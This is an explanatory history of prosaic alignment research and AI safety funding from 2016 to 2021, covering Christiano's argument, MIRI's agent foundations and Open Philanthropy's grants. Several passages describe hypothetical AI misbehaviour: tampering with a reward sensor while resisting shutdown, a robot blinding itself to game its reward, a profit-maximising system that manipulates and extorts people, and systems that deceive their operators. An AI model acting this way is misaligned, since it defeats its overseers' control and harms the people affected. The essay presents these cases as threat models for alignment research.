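# Prosaic alignment in early AI safety funding, 2016 to 2021

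## AI safety research and its funders in 2016

Prosaic alignment is research on making AI systems try to do what their operators want. It is based on the assumption that powerful AI will come from scaling up existing machine learning, without new ideas about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for it in November 2016. The AI safety field spent less than $7 million that year, and its largest research group worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Over the next five years, a handful of philanthropic funders had to decide how much to give to each approach.

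In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a program until it does well on examples, instead of writing out the rules for the task. Reinforcement learning is the branch in which the program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder Open Philanthropy, explained this to non-technical readers in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His example was DeepMind's Atari player, which chose controller inputs and took the game score as its reward. He then described how the same method could go wrong outside a video game. A system that was good enough at learning might tamper with its reward sensor so that it always showed the maximum, and then keep anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would formally solve the problem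 the programmers set, but probably would not be what they wanted. The behavior might emerge only once the system was sophisticated and had seen a lot of real-world data, so the system could look safe in every earlier test.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want. Open Philanthropy similarly asked for systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended". Some researchers used a stricter definition, calling a system aligned only if its goals were also good.

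In 2016, timelines, or estimates of when powerful AI would arrive, ranged very widely. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered this estimate only moderately robust, and thought it quite plausible that such AI was more than a century away. He put little weight on surveys of AI researchers because he believed most respondents had answered off the cuff, and relied more on long conversations with a few technical advisers.

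### Two styles of research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, was the center of research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The core of this research was highly reliable agent design, the search for complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, defended this approach by arguing that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers. They cited a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm designed to produce an oscillator instead used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this, and a more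 intelligent search would find stranger solutions.

Soares and Fallenstein first wanted an exact statement of the problem that an intelligent system solves. They used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards through it. Nobody can build the full tree, but a programmer who understands it can explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general, which was a long way off. For instance, the best existing model of ideal prediction places the predictor outside the world it observes, whereas a real AI system is part of that world and runs on hardware inside it. They listed how such a system should form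 beliefs about its surroundings as an open technical problem.

This research did not require guessing which techniques would eventually produce powerful AI. Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred, though they accepted the risk that work begun so early might prove irrelevant.

The second style began from systems that already existed. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They illustrated each with a robot that cleans offices:

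- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: paid for an office free of messes, it disables its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside lost phones, but can only occasionally ask people which is which.
- Safe exploration: it should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
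- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

These problems are harder than they look. Penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings might stop it from breaking a vase, but it would also make the robot resist changes that other people make. One could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each problem that researchers could run immediately. For distributional shift, they suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence estimates remained reliable on noisy or accented speech.

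They explicitly contrasted their work with MIRI's, which they placed "at a more philosophical level" and said had not focused much on modern machine learning. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, called most earlier discussion of AI safety very hypothetical and speculative. The subjects still overlapped. A robot that blinds itself to earn its reward poses a similar problem to a system that tampers with its reward sensor, which MIRI had also studied. The institutions were also less neatly divided than their styles of research, since by September 2016 MIRI (2016) had a second agenda, on machine learning, beside the one on agent foundations. Research on machine learning systems also need not involve experiments, which matters a good deal for any later count of who was doing it.

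*Concrete Problems* had six authors, four of whom advised Open Philanthropy: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Christiano. In a short post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) described the four as "friends and technical advisors" and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research his organisation would be most excited to fund. He had already listed the risk of an echo chamber around his closest advisers as one of his reservations. Open Philanthropy had therefore heard the case for machine learning work before it made its later funding decisions.

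### Who paid

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm that could look at any cause, in partnership with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and their foundation, Good Ventures. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became a separate organisation in June 2017, as Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, recounts. Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and the money came mostly from Good Ventures. (The organisation has gone by the name Coefficient Giving (2025) since November 2025.)

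Open Philanthropy made AI one of its main priorities in 2016. Karnofsky had long thought the cause important and neglected, but he doubted whether anyone could do useful work so early. If the methods behind transformative AI looked nothing like current ones, early technical research would probably be wasted. By May 2016 he gave this objection less weight, partly because it was weaker if AI arrived within 20 years, and partly because his advisers had shown him open problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was scarcer than money and that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, ones that staff could assess quickly. The largest grant he found that year was $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. It brought Open Philanthropy's total for AI risk to about $7.5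 million, according to Lifeboat's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a repost of an article on technology donors.

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, used a $10 million donation from Elon Musk to run what Open Philanthropy called the first formal request for proposals in the field. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported nearly 300 applicants and 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that so that the panel could fund every proposal it ranked among the strongest. The winners included a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, a study of AI's economic effects, another of autonomous weapons, and several projects on how machines might learn what people value, one of them led by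 Christiano. Deep learning, the approach behind most of the recent advances in AI, was somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that long applications and small budgets had put off some strong teams at leading institutions.

Two funds that appear often in later years did not yet exist in 2016. One of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, began in February 2017 as the "Far Future" option of EA Funds, a service that let donors in the effective altruism movement pool their gifts and have a specialist choose the grants. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, named Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy program officer, as its first manager, so the fund was initially hardly independent of Open Philanthropy. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) grant report, Beckstead explained that he had given a new support organisation $14,838 of the $50,000 it asked for because that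 was all the money the fund had. Its spending reached $1.4 million in 2020, as its managers reported in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant round. By the time EA Funds announced in 2026 that the fund was closing, it had granted just under $35 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. It organises applications and assessors but does not hold a large endowment, and donors such as Tallinn pay for the grants.

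Individual donors mattered more in 2016 than they would later. Blake Borgeson gave MIRI $300,000 that year, and MIRI relied on its regular fundraisers even after Open Philanthropy made its first grant there. Companies also paid for safety research by employing the people who did it.

### How much the field spent

The best figures for these years come from Sebastian Farquhar, who added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and sorted them by type of work. He published the figures through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and AI Impacts posted a copy, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, in February 2017.

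| Spending, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Technical research, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| **All technical research** | **0.95** | **2.35** | **4.66** |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
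| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** |

In 2014 almost all AI safety funding went through two organisations, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit safety programme, but most of these programmes were very small. MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent in 2014. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived at the very end of the year. OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. This made a total of about a dozen researchers, excluding academics on grants. For comparison, OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion to the company's work on AI as a whole.

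The industry estimate is the least certain in the table. Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much of their time they spent on safety and counted each full-time post as $300,000, including overheads and computing. At that rate, $1.6 million pays for a little over five researchers for a year. That fits his headcount for December but looks high for the whole year, because DeepMind did most of its hiring near the end. The method also exaggerates growth. Several people moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during the period, and in his model a researcher who had little funding before the move could cost about ten times as much afterwards while doing much the same work.

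He left out mainstream computer science research on verification, transparency and control, however relevant it might prove, because he had no good way to judge it or find its budgets. Under a wider definition of safety, the field would be larger and include more machine learning.

Finally, Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it, whereas most lists of grants use the date of the award. The choice makes a large difference when totals are this small. Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million for the Berkeley centre equals more than four-fifths of his total for the field's 2016 spending, but little of it can be included in that total because a new centre takes years to hire. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round alone, nearly ten times Farquhar's 2016 total, although that round also supported work outside AI.

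Farquhar sorted technical research by employer rather than by method, so his table does not show how much went to machine learning systems and how much to agent foundations. He wrote that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent research project and that, for the sake of diversity, the field needed more senior researchers from within AI to take *Concrete Problems* and other agendas forward.

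## The 2016 argument for aligning scaled-up machine learning

In a blog post of 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He thought people might build human-level AI with existing methods. If they did so tomorrow, nobody would know how to align it, and building it would not necessarily teach them how. But researchers could start work on the problem at once, because they already knew roughly what kind of system they would have to align.

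Christiano was writing against people who preferred to wait, either because they expected to solve the problem when it arose or because they thought nobody could do meaningful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. Karnofsky had held a mild version of this doubt until 2016. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI is plausible, people may already know what the problem will look like. If they can do nothing useful now, they should expect trouble later, when they will know only a little more.

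### Prosaic AGI and the trouble with rewards

Prosaic AGI would replicate human behaviour without any new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn a lot, such as which known approach succeeds and how to design and train very large models. Paul Christiano expected none of this to change the alignment problem much. He thought researchers might work several times more efficiently once they had the system, but they would not go from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the solution.

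Paul Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required an understanding of how to think. He also argued that a person forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the same family of designs, and 20–40% if asked what AGI without new ideas would look like. This is weak evidence, since nobody asked people this in 1990 and hindsight makes the answer easy to imagine. However, a one-in-ten chance was enough for the rest of his argument.

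Christiano expected developers to train a superhuman system of this kind by reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to reach superhuman performance. The reward has to be something a computer can calculate, such as a company's profit, and nobody knew how to write a reward for doing what people want.

Paul Christiano's example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a business that runs as software and has become very good at maximising profit through reinforcement learning. It might make and sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy, and extort or manipulate people when that is profitable. The shareholders can capture the value it creates as long as they control its hardware and its reward signal. Everyone else is likely to benefit as long as existing laws can govern it, even if it reinvests all its profits. Both conditions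 fail once such organisations are much more powerful than their shareholders and the police. The training never included the shareholders' wider interests, so nothing protects those interests once the shareholders lose control.

Years later, a commenter objected that a trained system does not necessarily end up pursuing reward. The commenter argued that rewards change how a system thinks during training, so wisely chosen ones might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that the trained system need not be trying to get reward, but answered that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would have the desired effect. This seems right, and it means his argument requires only that developers cannot choose which goals their training produces, even if the system does not become a pure profit-maximiser.

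People could respond to unaligned prosaic AGI by refusing to let powerful systems act on their own, or by handicapping them enough to keep control. Christiano thought this would be precarious, because any company or country could gain an advantage by cheating, and if the systems were very powerful, a few cheats might rapidly overtake the honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope, but with a significant risk of permanent damage, which would be greater if AI progress was surprisingly fast or political relations were tense.

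### What ignorance of the details costs

Christiano argued that there is a limit to how much more efficient alignment work would be if researchers waited for a finished system. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on one unknown detail, such as the system's large-scale architecture, and the most likely possibility has probability p. A researcher who bets on that possibility today has a chance p of working on the right problem. Knowing the answer in advance would raise that chance to 1, which would multiply the expected value of the work by at most 1/p. With four equally likely designs, the gain is at most fourfold. With three designs that have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it is at most twofold.

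One reader pointed out that a whole field would not put all its effort into one design. If researchers divided their effort in proportion to those three probabilities and the 20% design turned out to be right, only a fifth of their effort would have gone into it, and advance knowledge would have made them five times as productive. Christiano replied that he meant the expected value of the first unit of effort, and agreed that unlucky researchers could do much worse. On average, a field that spreads its effort this way spends 38% of it on the right design (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), so advance knowledge would make it about 2.6 times as productive, instead of twice, which is still a modest disadvantage of starting early.

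The loss is modest only if the list of possibilities is short. With a hundred equally likely designs, the loss could be as large as a factor of 100, and waiting would look sensible. Christiano thought that the details most likely to be critical were large-scale architectural decisions, where there are comparatively few options. Existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most other details, such as the exact optimisation method. He also thought it was too early to worry about dependence on details, because the field did not yet have a plausible approach for even one setting of them.

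Researchers must also be able to write the list. The definition of prosaic AGI guarantees that they can, because it rules out ideas that nobody has had yet. If AGI does depend on such an idea, researchers have no p to put into the formula. For that case, Christiano relied on the looser claim that whatever AGI people build will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause anyway.

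He considered the possibility that early work might have no value because alignment would turn out to be very easy. In that case, he argued, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now, or at least find a candidate solution, and then move on. This again assumes that the problem is about as easy to work on before the systems exist as afterwards.

### How much early AI counts

Christiano also favoured this work because of timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because the research has diminishing returns. An hour spent in 2016 is a much larger share of the work finished in time if AI arrives soon, and adds little if many other people work on alignment first.

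The following calculation extends Christiano's. Let q be the probability that AI arrives within 15 years, and let an hour's work be worth 10 units if it does and 1 unit if it does not. The expected value of the hour is 10q + (1 − q), of which 10q comes from the early case. If q is 10%, early AI contributes 1.0 and later AI 0.9, so early AI accounts for 53% of the expected value. If q is 20%, the contributions are 2.0 and 0.8, and the share is 71%. So someone who is 90% sure that AI will not arrive within 15 years should still care slightly more about the case in which it does.

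The table gives the share of an hour's expected value that comes from early AI, for Christiano's factor and two smaller ones.

| Chance of AI within 15 years | Early work counts the same | 3 times as much | 10 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The factor matters a great deal, and Christiano offered it only as a guess from simple heuristics. With a factor of 10, early AI accounts for half the value once its probability reaches about 9%, slightly below the probability Karnofsky had published for transformative AI within 20 years. With a factor of 3, that probability would have to reach 25%.

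The calculation also assumes that an hour's research can produce useful results before AI arrives. If a line of work needs 20 years to mature and AI arrives in ten, an hour of it is worth very little, however few other people are working on the problem. Some early work also becomes more valuable with time. An hour that draws a capable student into the field has benefits for longer if AI arrives later, so a factor of 10 is probably too high for field-building.

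These figures alone do not favour prosaic alignment over other research, so Christiano also needed the premise that AI is much more likely to be prosaic if it arrives early, since there will have been less time for new ideas. As an invented example of how the two premises combine, suppose there is a 10% chance of early AI, and that AI will be prosaic with a probability of 80% if it is early and 20% if it is late. The overall probability of prosaic AGI is then 26%, but when cases are weighted by the importance of an hour's work, the prosaic ones account for 52% of the value. Someone can therefore think prosaic AGI fairly unlikely and still want it to be the largest focus of research.

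### Three meanings of "near-term"

It is tempting to call research of this kind near-term, but the word can mean three things:

- The research matters most if powerful AI arrives soon.
- It produces results quickly.
- Researchers can use it on systems that already exist.

Christiano claimed that prosaic alignment matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, but he described the known proposals as research projects with "an unpredictable and potentially long timetable". Researchers could not use them on the systems of 2016, since they would have needed some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. He said that people could already write a program that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of adjustment, but nobody could write the program that would align it. He thought that having a concrete model to work with was one of the best ways to make progress, although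 a researcher can reason about a model for years without running an experiment.

Other research of the time was near-term in different ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments that people could run immediately. In its autumn 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI described a "very ambitious" 2020 benchmark for some of its highly abstract work. The benchmark was a full version of AIXI (a mathematical model of an ideal agent) in which the agent is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's researchers expected agent foundations to help whether AI came early or late.

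MIRI's second agenda, on machine learning, came closer to Christiano's position. In the discussion of the appeal, MIRI explained that this agenda assumed a relatively pessimistic scenario, with perhaps little time left and AI systems not much more principled than deep learning. Unlike Christiano, MIRI expected to need deep new insights into intelligence before anyone could align such systems.

The argument from timing gives a funder a reason to pay for slow theoretical work on machine learning. A funder who wants results within two years, or experiments on current models, needs a different argument and may well fund different people.

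### MIRI's objection

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, thought that only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI were "alignable", and that developers were unlikely to find one without a fairly principled understanding of how their systems reasoned. MIRI therefore devoted most of its research to ideas that might move the rest of the field towards alignable designs.

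Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the most useful account of the dispute. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed readers to it and to a second post, in which she explained the motives for highly reliable agent design. Taylor described a choice between "messy" and "principled" AI. Messy AI, which would include prosaic AGI, comes from brute-force search or from gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small corrections. Principled AI would rest on theories that resemble Bayesian probability, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence.

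Both sides believed that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a silly one, and that very advanced systems would by default try to gain resources and deceive their operators. They also agreed that patching one specific failure usually leaves the underlying problem in place. They disagreed about which research could help.

Taylor traced MIRI's approach to a belief that simple principles often underlie things that look confusing. Her example was minimax, Shannon's ideal solution to chess, which she described as an idealised version of planning. If someone trains a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true, the network must somehow handle uncertainty about unproved statements, but its builders learn nothing about how one ought to do this. MIRI's researchers thought it would be strange to expect a system to be aligned if nobody could explain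 its reasoning the way one can explain minimax.

Her second post described how things might go wrong. She distinguished a system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which emerges in training and which they do not understand by default. In DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, the tree search is top-level reasoning, and the way the neural network picks out promising moves is subsystem reasoning. MIRI expected the first AI systems that could decisively change the world's situation to be good at choosing actions for their consequences. If AI development continued as usual, this skill would arise in a subsystem, along with a goal that was more or less random and therefore in conflict with human interests.

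Soares corrected one point when he read this. He feared that developers could build a very capable system without understanding good reasoning, and that such a system would be much harder to align. He would have been less worried if he had thought they needed that understanding.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had led to the post, was most sceptical of the premise about planning. He argued that AlphaGo reasons about the consequences of moves but has no conception of the physical world, and that the first very powerful systems might be similarly limited. He also suspected that training would often push a system's goals towards something reasonable. Taylor doubted this because systems with very different ultimate goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful, and so would look similar in training.

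According to Taylor, Christiano believed that almost all technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a good reason. Statisticians, for example, can guarantee how well a model will do on new data that resembles its training data. They cannot do so when the new data is recognisably different, because they cannot determine from the training data which models will still work. On this view, a researcher should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for such obstacles. Christiano also wanted aligned systems to be nearly as efficient as unaligned ones. Alignment researchers were a small fraction of all AI researchers and could not expect to beat everyone else with methods of their own, so they had to find a way to align whatever methods worked best. His proposal relied on people overseeing an AI system with help from other AI systems.

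### Christiano's two replies

In the November post, Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for infeasibility. A claim that a problem cannot be solved covers every possible solution, just as a claim that a computer system cannot be broken into covers every possible attack. His reply is a good answer to anyone who was confident that prosaic alignment was impossible. MIRI was also in a weak position to dispute it, since it acknowledged that it had not yet written up most of the ideas that set its priorities apart.

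The reply is much weaker against a milder pessimism. MIRI had described itself only as relatively pessimistic, and someone dividing a research budget needs an estimate of the probability of success rather than proof that success is impossible. If the chance of success is 5% instead of 50%, the expected value of the research is ten times lower, which cancels the whole advantage that Christiano attached to early AI. Taylor also noticed a similar difficulty with Christiano's own aim, since it may be far easier to find a single good AI system than a way to turn any unaligned system into an aligned one that can compete with it.

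Christiano also replied that it would be extremely valuable to show that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible. If it was, people could not build prosaic AGI first and quickly catch up on alignment afterwards, so avoiding a catastrophe would depend on coordination. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of this kind before they seriously considered a different approach to building AI.

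This argument works if failed research ends in a clear result. Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than either side, did not expect one. In a comment on Taylor's account, he wrote that some possible designs are almost certainly both efficient and aligned, so researchers were unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody could build such a system. He thought aligned systems would probably just take more time and money to build, for many messy reasons, so years of research could produce neither a solution nor a proof that one was impossible.

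Christiano answered that he would take AI research programmes one at a time. For each, he wanted a recipe that turned its methods into a harmless and competitive system, using extra resources that grew more slowly than those the programme itself required. If he could show that a programme allowed no such recipe, he expected to be able to convince people to treat it with care. He already had a possible example in a system that learns to predict how a person would rate a translation and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

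A result like that would be worth having even though it covered only one method, but it is less clear that it would change anyone's behaviour. Christiano argues that developers gain an advantage by skimping on safety, which gives them a motive to dispute the result or switch to a method it does not cover. If the research stalls without a result, a funder cannot easily tell whether the problem is impossible or the researchers needed more time.

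Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's approach, but thought its particular difficulties were a reason to pursue others in parallel. The two sides did not settle the matter. According to a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Many informed people in 2016 and 2017 saw no sign that machine learning was leading to AGI. JASON, a group of scientific advisers, found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" in a report to the US Department of Defense. MIRI mentioned the report in a newsletter that also linked to an analysis by the data scientist Sarah Constantin. She argued that machine learning performance rose at best in proportion to processing power, and that deep learning had broken with earlier trends in image and speech recognition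 but not in language processing.

The breakthrough in language came soon afterwards. The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks that first learned to predict text, and they can do long stretches of skilled work in software and mathematics. Developers built them with far more data and computing power and with many improvements in architecture and training. A critic could call some of those improvements new ideas, but they are mostly ideas about how to train networks well, the kind Christiano expected people to learn on the way to prosaic AGI. He had claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, and in hindsight he could have put it much higher.

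In November 2016, Paul Christiano saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI in the next 10 to 20 years, if prosaic AGI was possible at all. That period, from November 2026 to November 2036, has only just begun. The 15 years in which he thought alignment work would matter most end in November 2031.

Christiano's expectation about reinforcement learning was less accurate, at least at first. Developers trained language models mainly to imitate human-written text and added reinforcement learning afterwards. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* attributes these models' competence largely to imitation, and argues that imitation also makes it easy to coax helpful and honest behaviour from them. If so, Christiano's premise was too strong when he argued that building prosaic AGI would not necessarily make alignment more approachable. As a by-product of building more capable models, developers got a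 starting point that already behaved somewhat like a cooperative person, without having to write a reward for human wishes. People who had waited to work on alignment would have faced an easier problem, at least for this generation of systems.

This advantage may not last. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that future AI will depend on reinforcement learning after all, and that such systems will treat people as a resource to manipulate and exploit, much like Christiano's profit-maximising organisation. Christiano was writing about superhuman systems, and human-written text is a limited guide to doing what no person can do. Since the early language models, developers have also used more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, where the reward is again concrete and easy to calculate.

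## How Open Philanthropy compared machine learning work with agent foundations

Open Philanthropy had already reviewed agent foundations when Christiano published his argument. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about the research. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. But by 2020 Open Philanthropy was covering about 60% of MIRI's budget, and it still gave much the same arguments for and against this support.

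### The 2016 review

MIRI's work fell outside the usual academic subfields, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best papers or results from the previous 18 months. It also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them, and because Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have collaborated on older work.

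All five results concerned highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. Under traditional probability theory, the chance that this digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because a calculation would settle it. Someone who cannot do the calculation would like to put the chance at about one in ten, and MIRI wanted a general theory that allowed this. The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reasoning that a program might need in order to check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult because they imply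 that a sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that proves the theorems needed for a chain of such checks, of any length chosen in advance.

Open Philanthropy had two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt) review each of the four written papers, and commissioned more reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, a method called logical induction, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisers and Nick Beckstead, who was leading the investigation, then met for a day to discuss what they had found.

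The outside reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the work was. The one who read Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Another thought that any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results of a different paper in a day or two. Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

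The advisers also considered whether the research would make AI safer if it succeeded. They generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial, and there was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. One adviser expected AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb and to use formal logic only where it was convenient. The adviser wrote that if powerful AI did work by proving theorems, it was probably much further away, so the problem was less urgent. Christiano's argument about timing also implies that agent foundations would matter most in the cases where researchers had the most time left to work on it.

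Some advisers rated the work less poorly than others. One found Fallenstein and Kumar's paper about as promising as other safety research, including the proposals submitted to the Future of Life Institute. Another, reviewing a paper on logical uncertainty, preferred research like a recent correction to Q-learning, a popular form of reinforcement learning. Standard Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and the corrected version is less prone to this and performs better.

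Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do that kind of work, so MIRI would add less there. He agreed with the advisers that people would probably build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reasoned, but he was more pessimistic than they were about aligning such systems and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of system came first. He compared the scale of such a change to the earlier shift from expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, to deep learning. His argument answers the consensus about deep learning only if a small group could help bring about a change of that size within 20 years, which the advisers had little reason to expect.

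Soares had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began. For one paper on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60% chance that an outside reviewer would find it "meh", and 20% each for good and bad. MIRI expected the reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence about its progress, although they still give a funder no positive evidence. This objection applies less to the advisers' doubts about deep learning, which concerned the work's relevance and did not depend on how difficult the mathematics was.

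Open Philanthropy had several reasons for giving MIRI money anyway. It was unsure of its verdict, and MIRI had worked on the problem for many years when few others did. It expected a grant to increase the number and variety of safety researchers without drawing many of them away from the leading AI companies. The advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in detail. But Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject. It also believed that safety research worked best close to the most advanced machine learning research, so it worried that only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on machine learning experience.

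The staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 as the most accurate signal of their attitude, and it was close to what they expected to give strong academic researchers. That winter MIRI listed both Beckstead and Dewey among the people who had recommended donating to it.

### Dewey's estimates

In July 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design. He had found it hard to get a crisp argument for the research from his many conversations with MIRI, so he reconstructed the simplest version he could. In this version, people will not be able to correct some advanced AI systems once the systems are capable enough. Developers without a satisfying description of how a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore start by understanding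 reasoning properly, much as basic science came before much reliable engineering.

Dewey agreed that existing descriptions of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. He doubted that MIRI's research would produce a description that developers could use. His doubts came with rough probabilities, which he expected to revise:

| Claim | Dewey's estimate |
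| --- | --- |
| The formalisms will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| Mature work of this kind would significantly help, if researchers did little else on alignment | 20% |
| It would significantly help, given reasonable amounts of other alignment research | 10% |
| Other research, especially "learning to reason from humans", is more promising | 75% |

Dewey's estimate was only 25% partly because he had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, was very close to what MIRI wanted, and two accomplished researchers had told him that it inspired them, but it did not seem to apply to any real system. The mathematics might also require too much computation, or use concepts that do not match how a neural network works. A large part of the 25% came from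 the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017, so his estimate for prosaic AI must have been lower.

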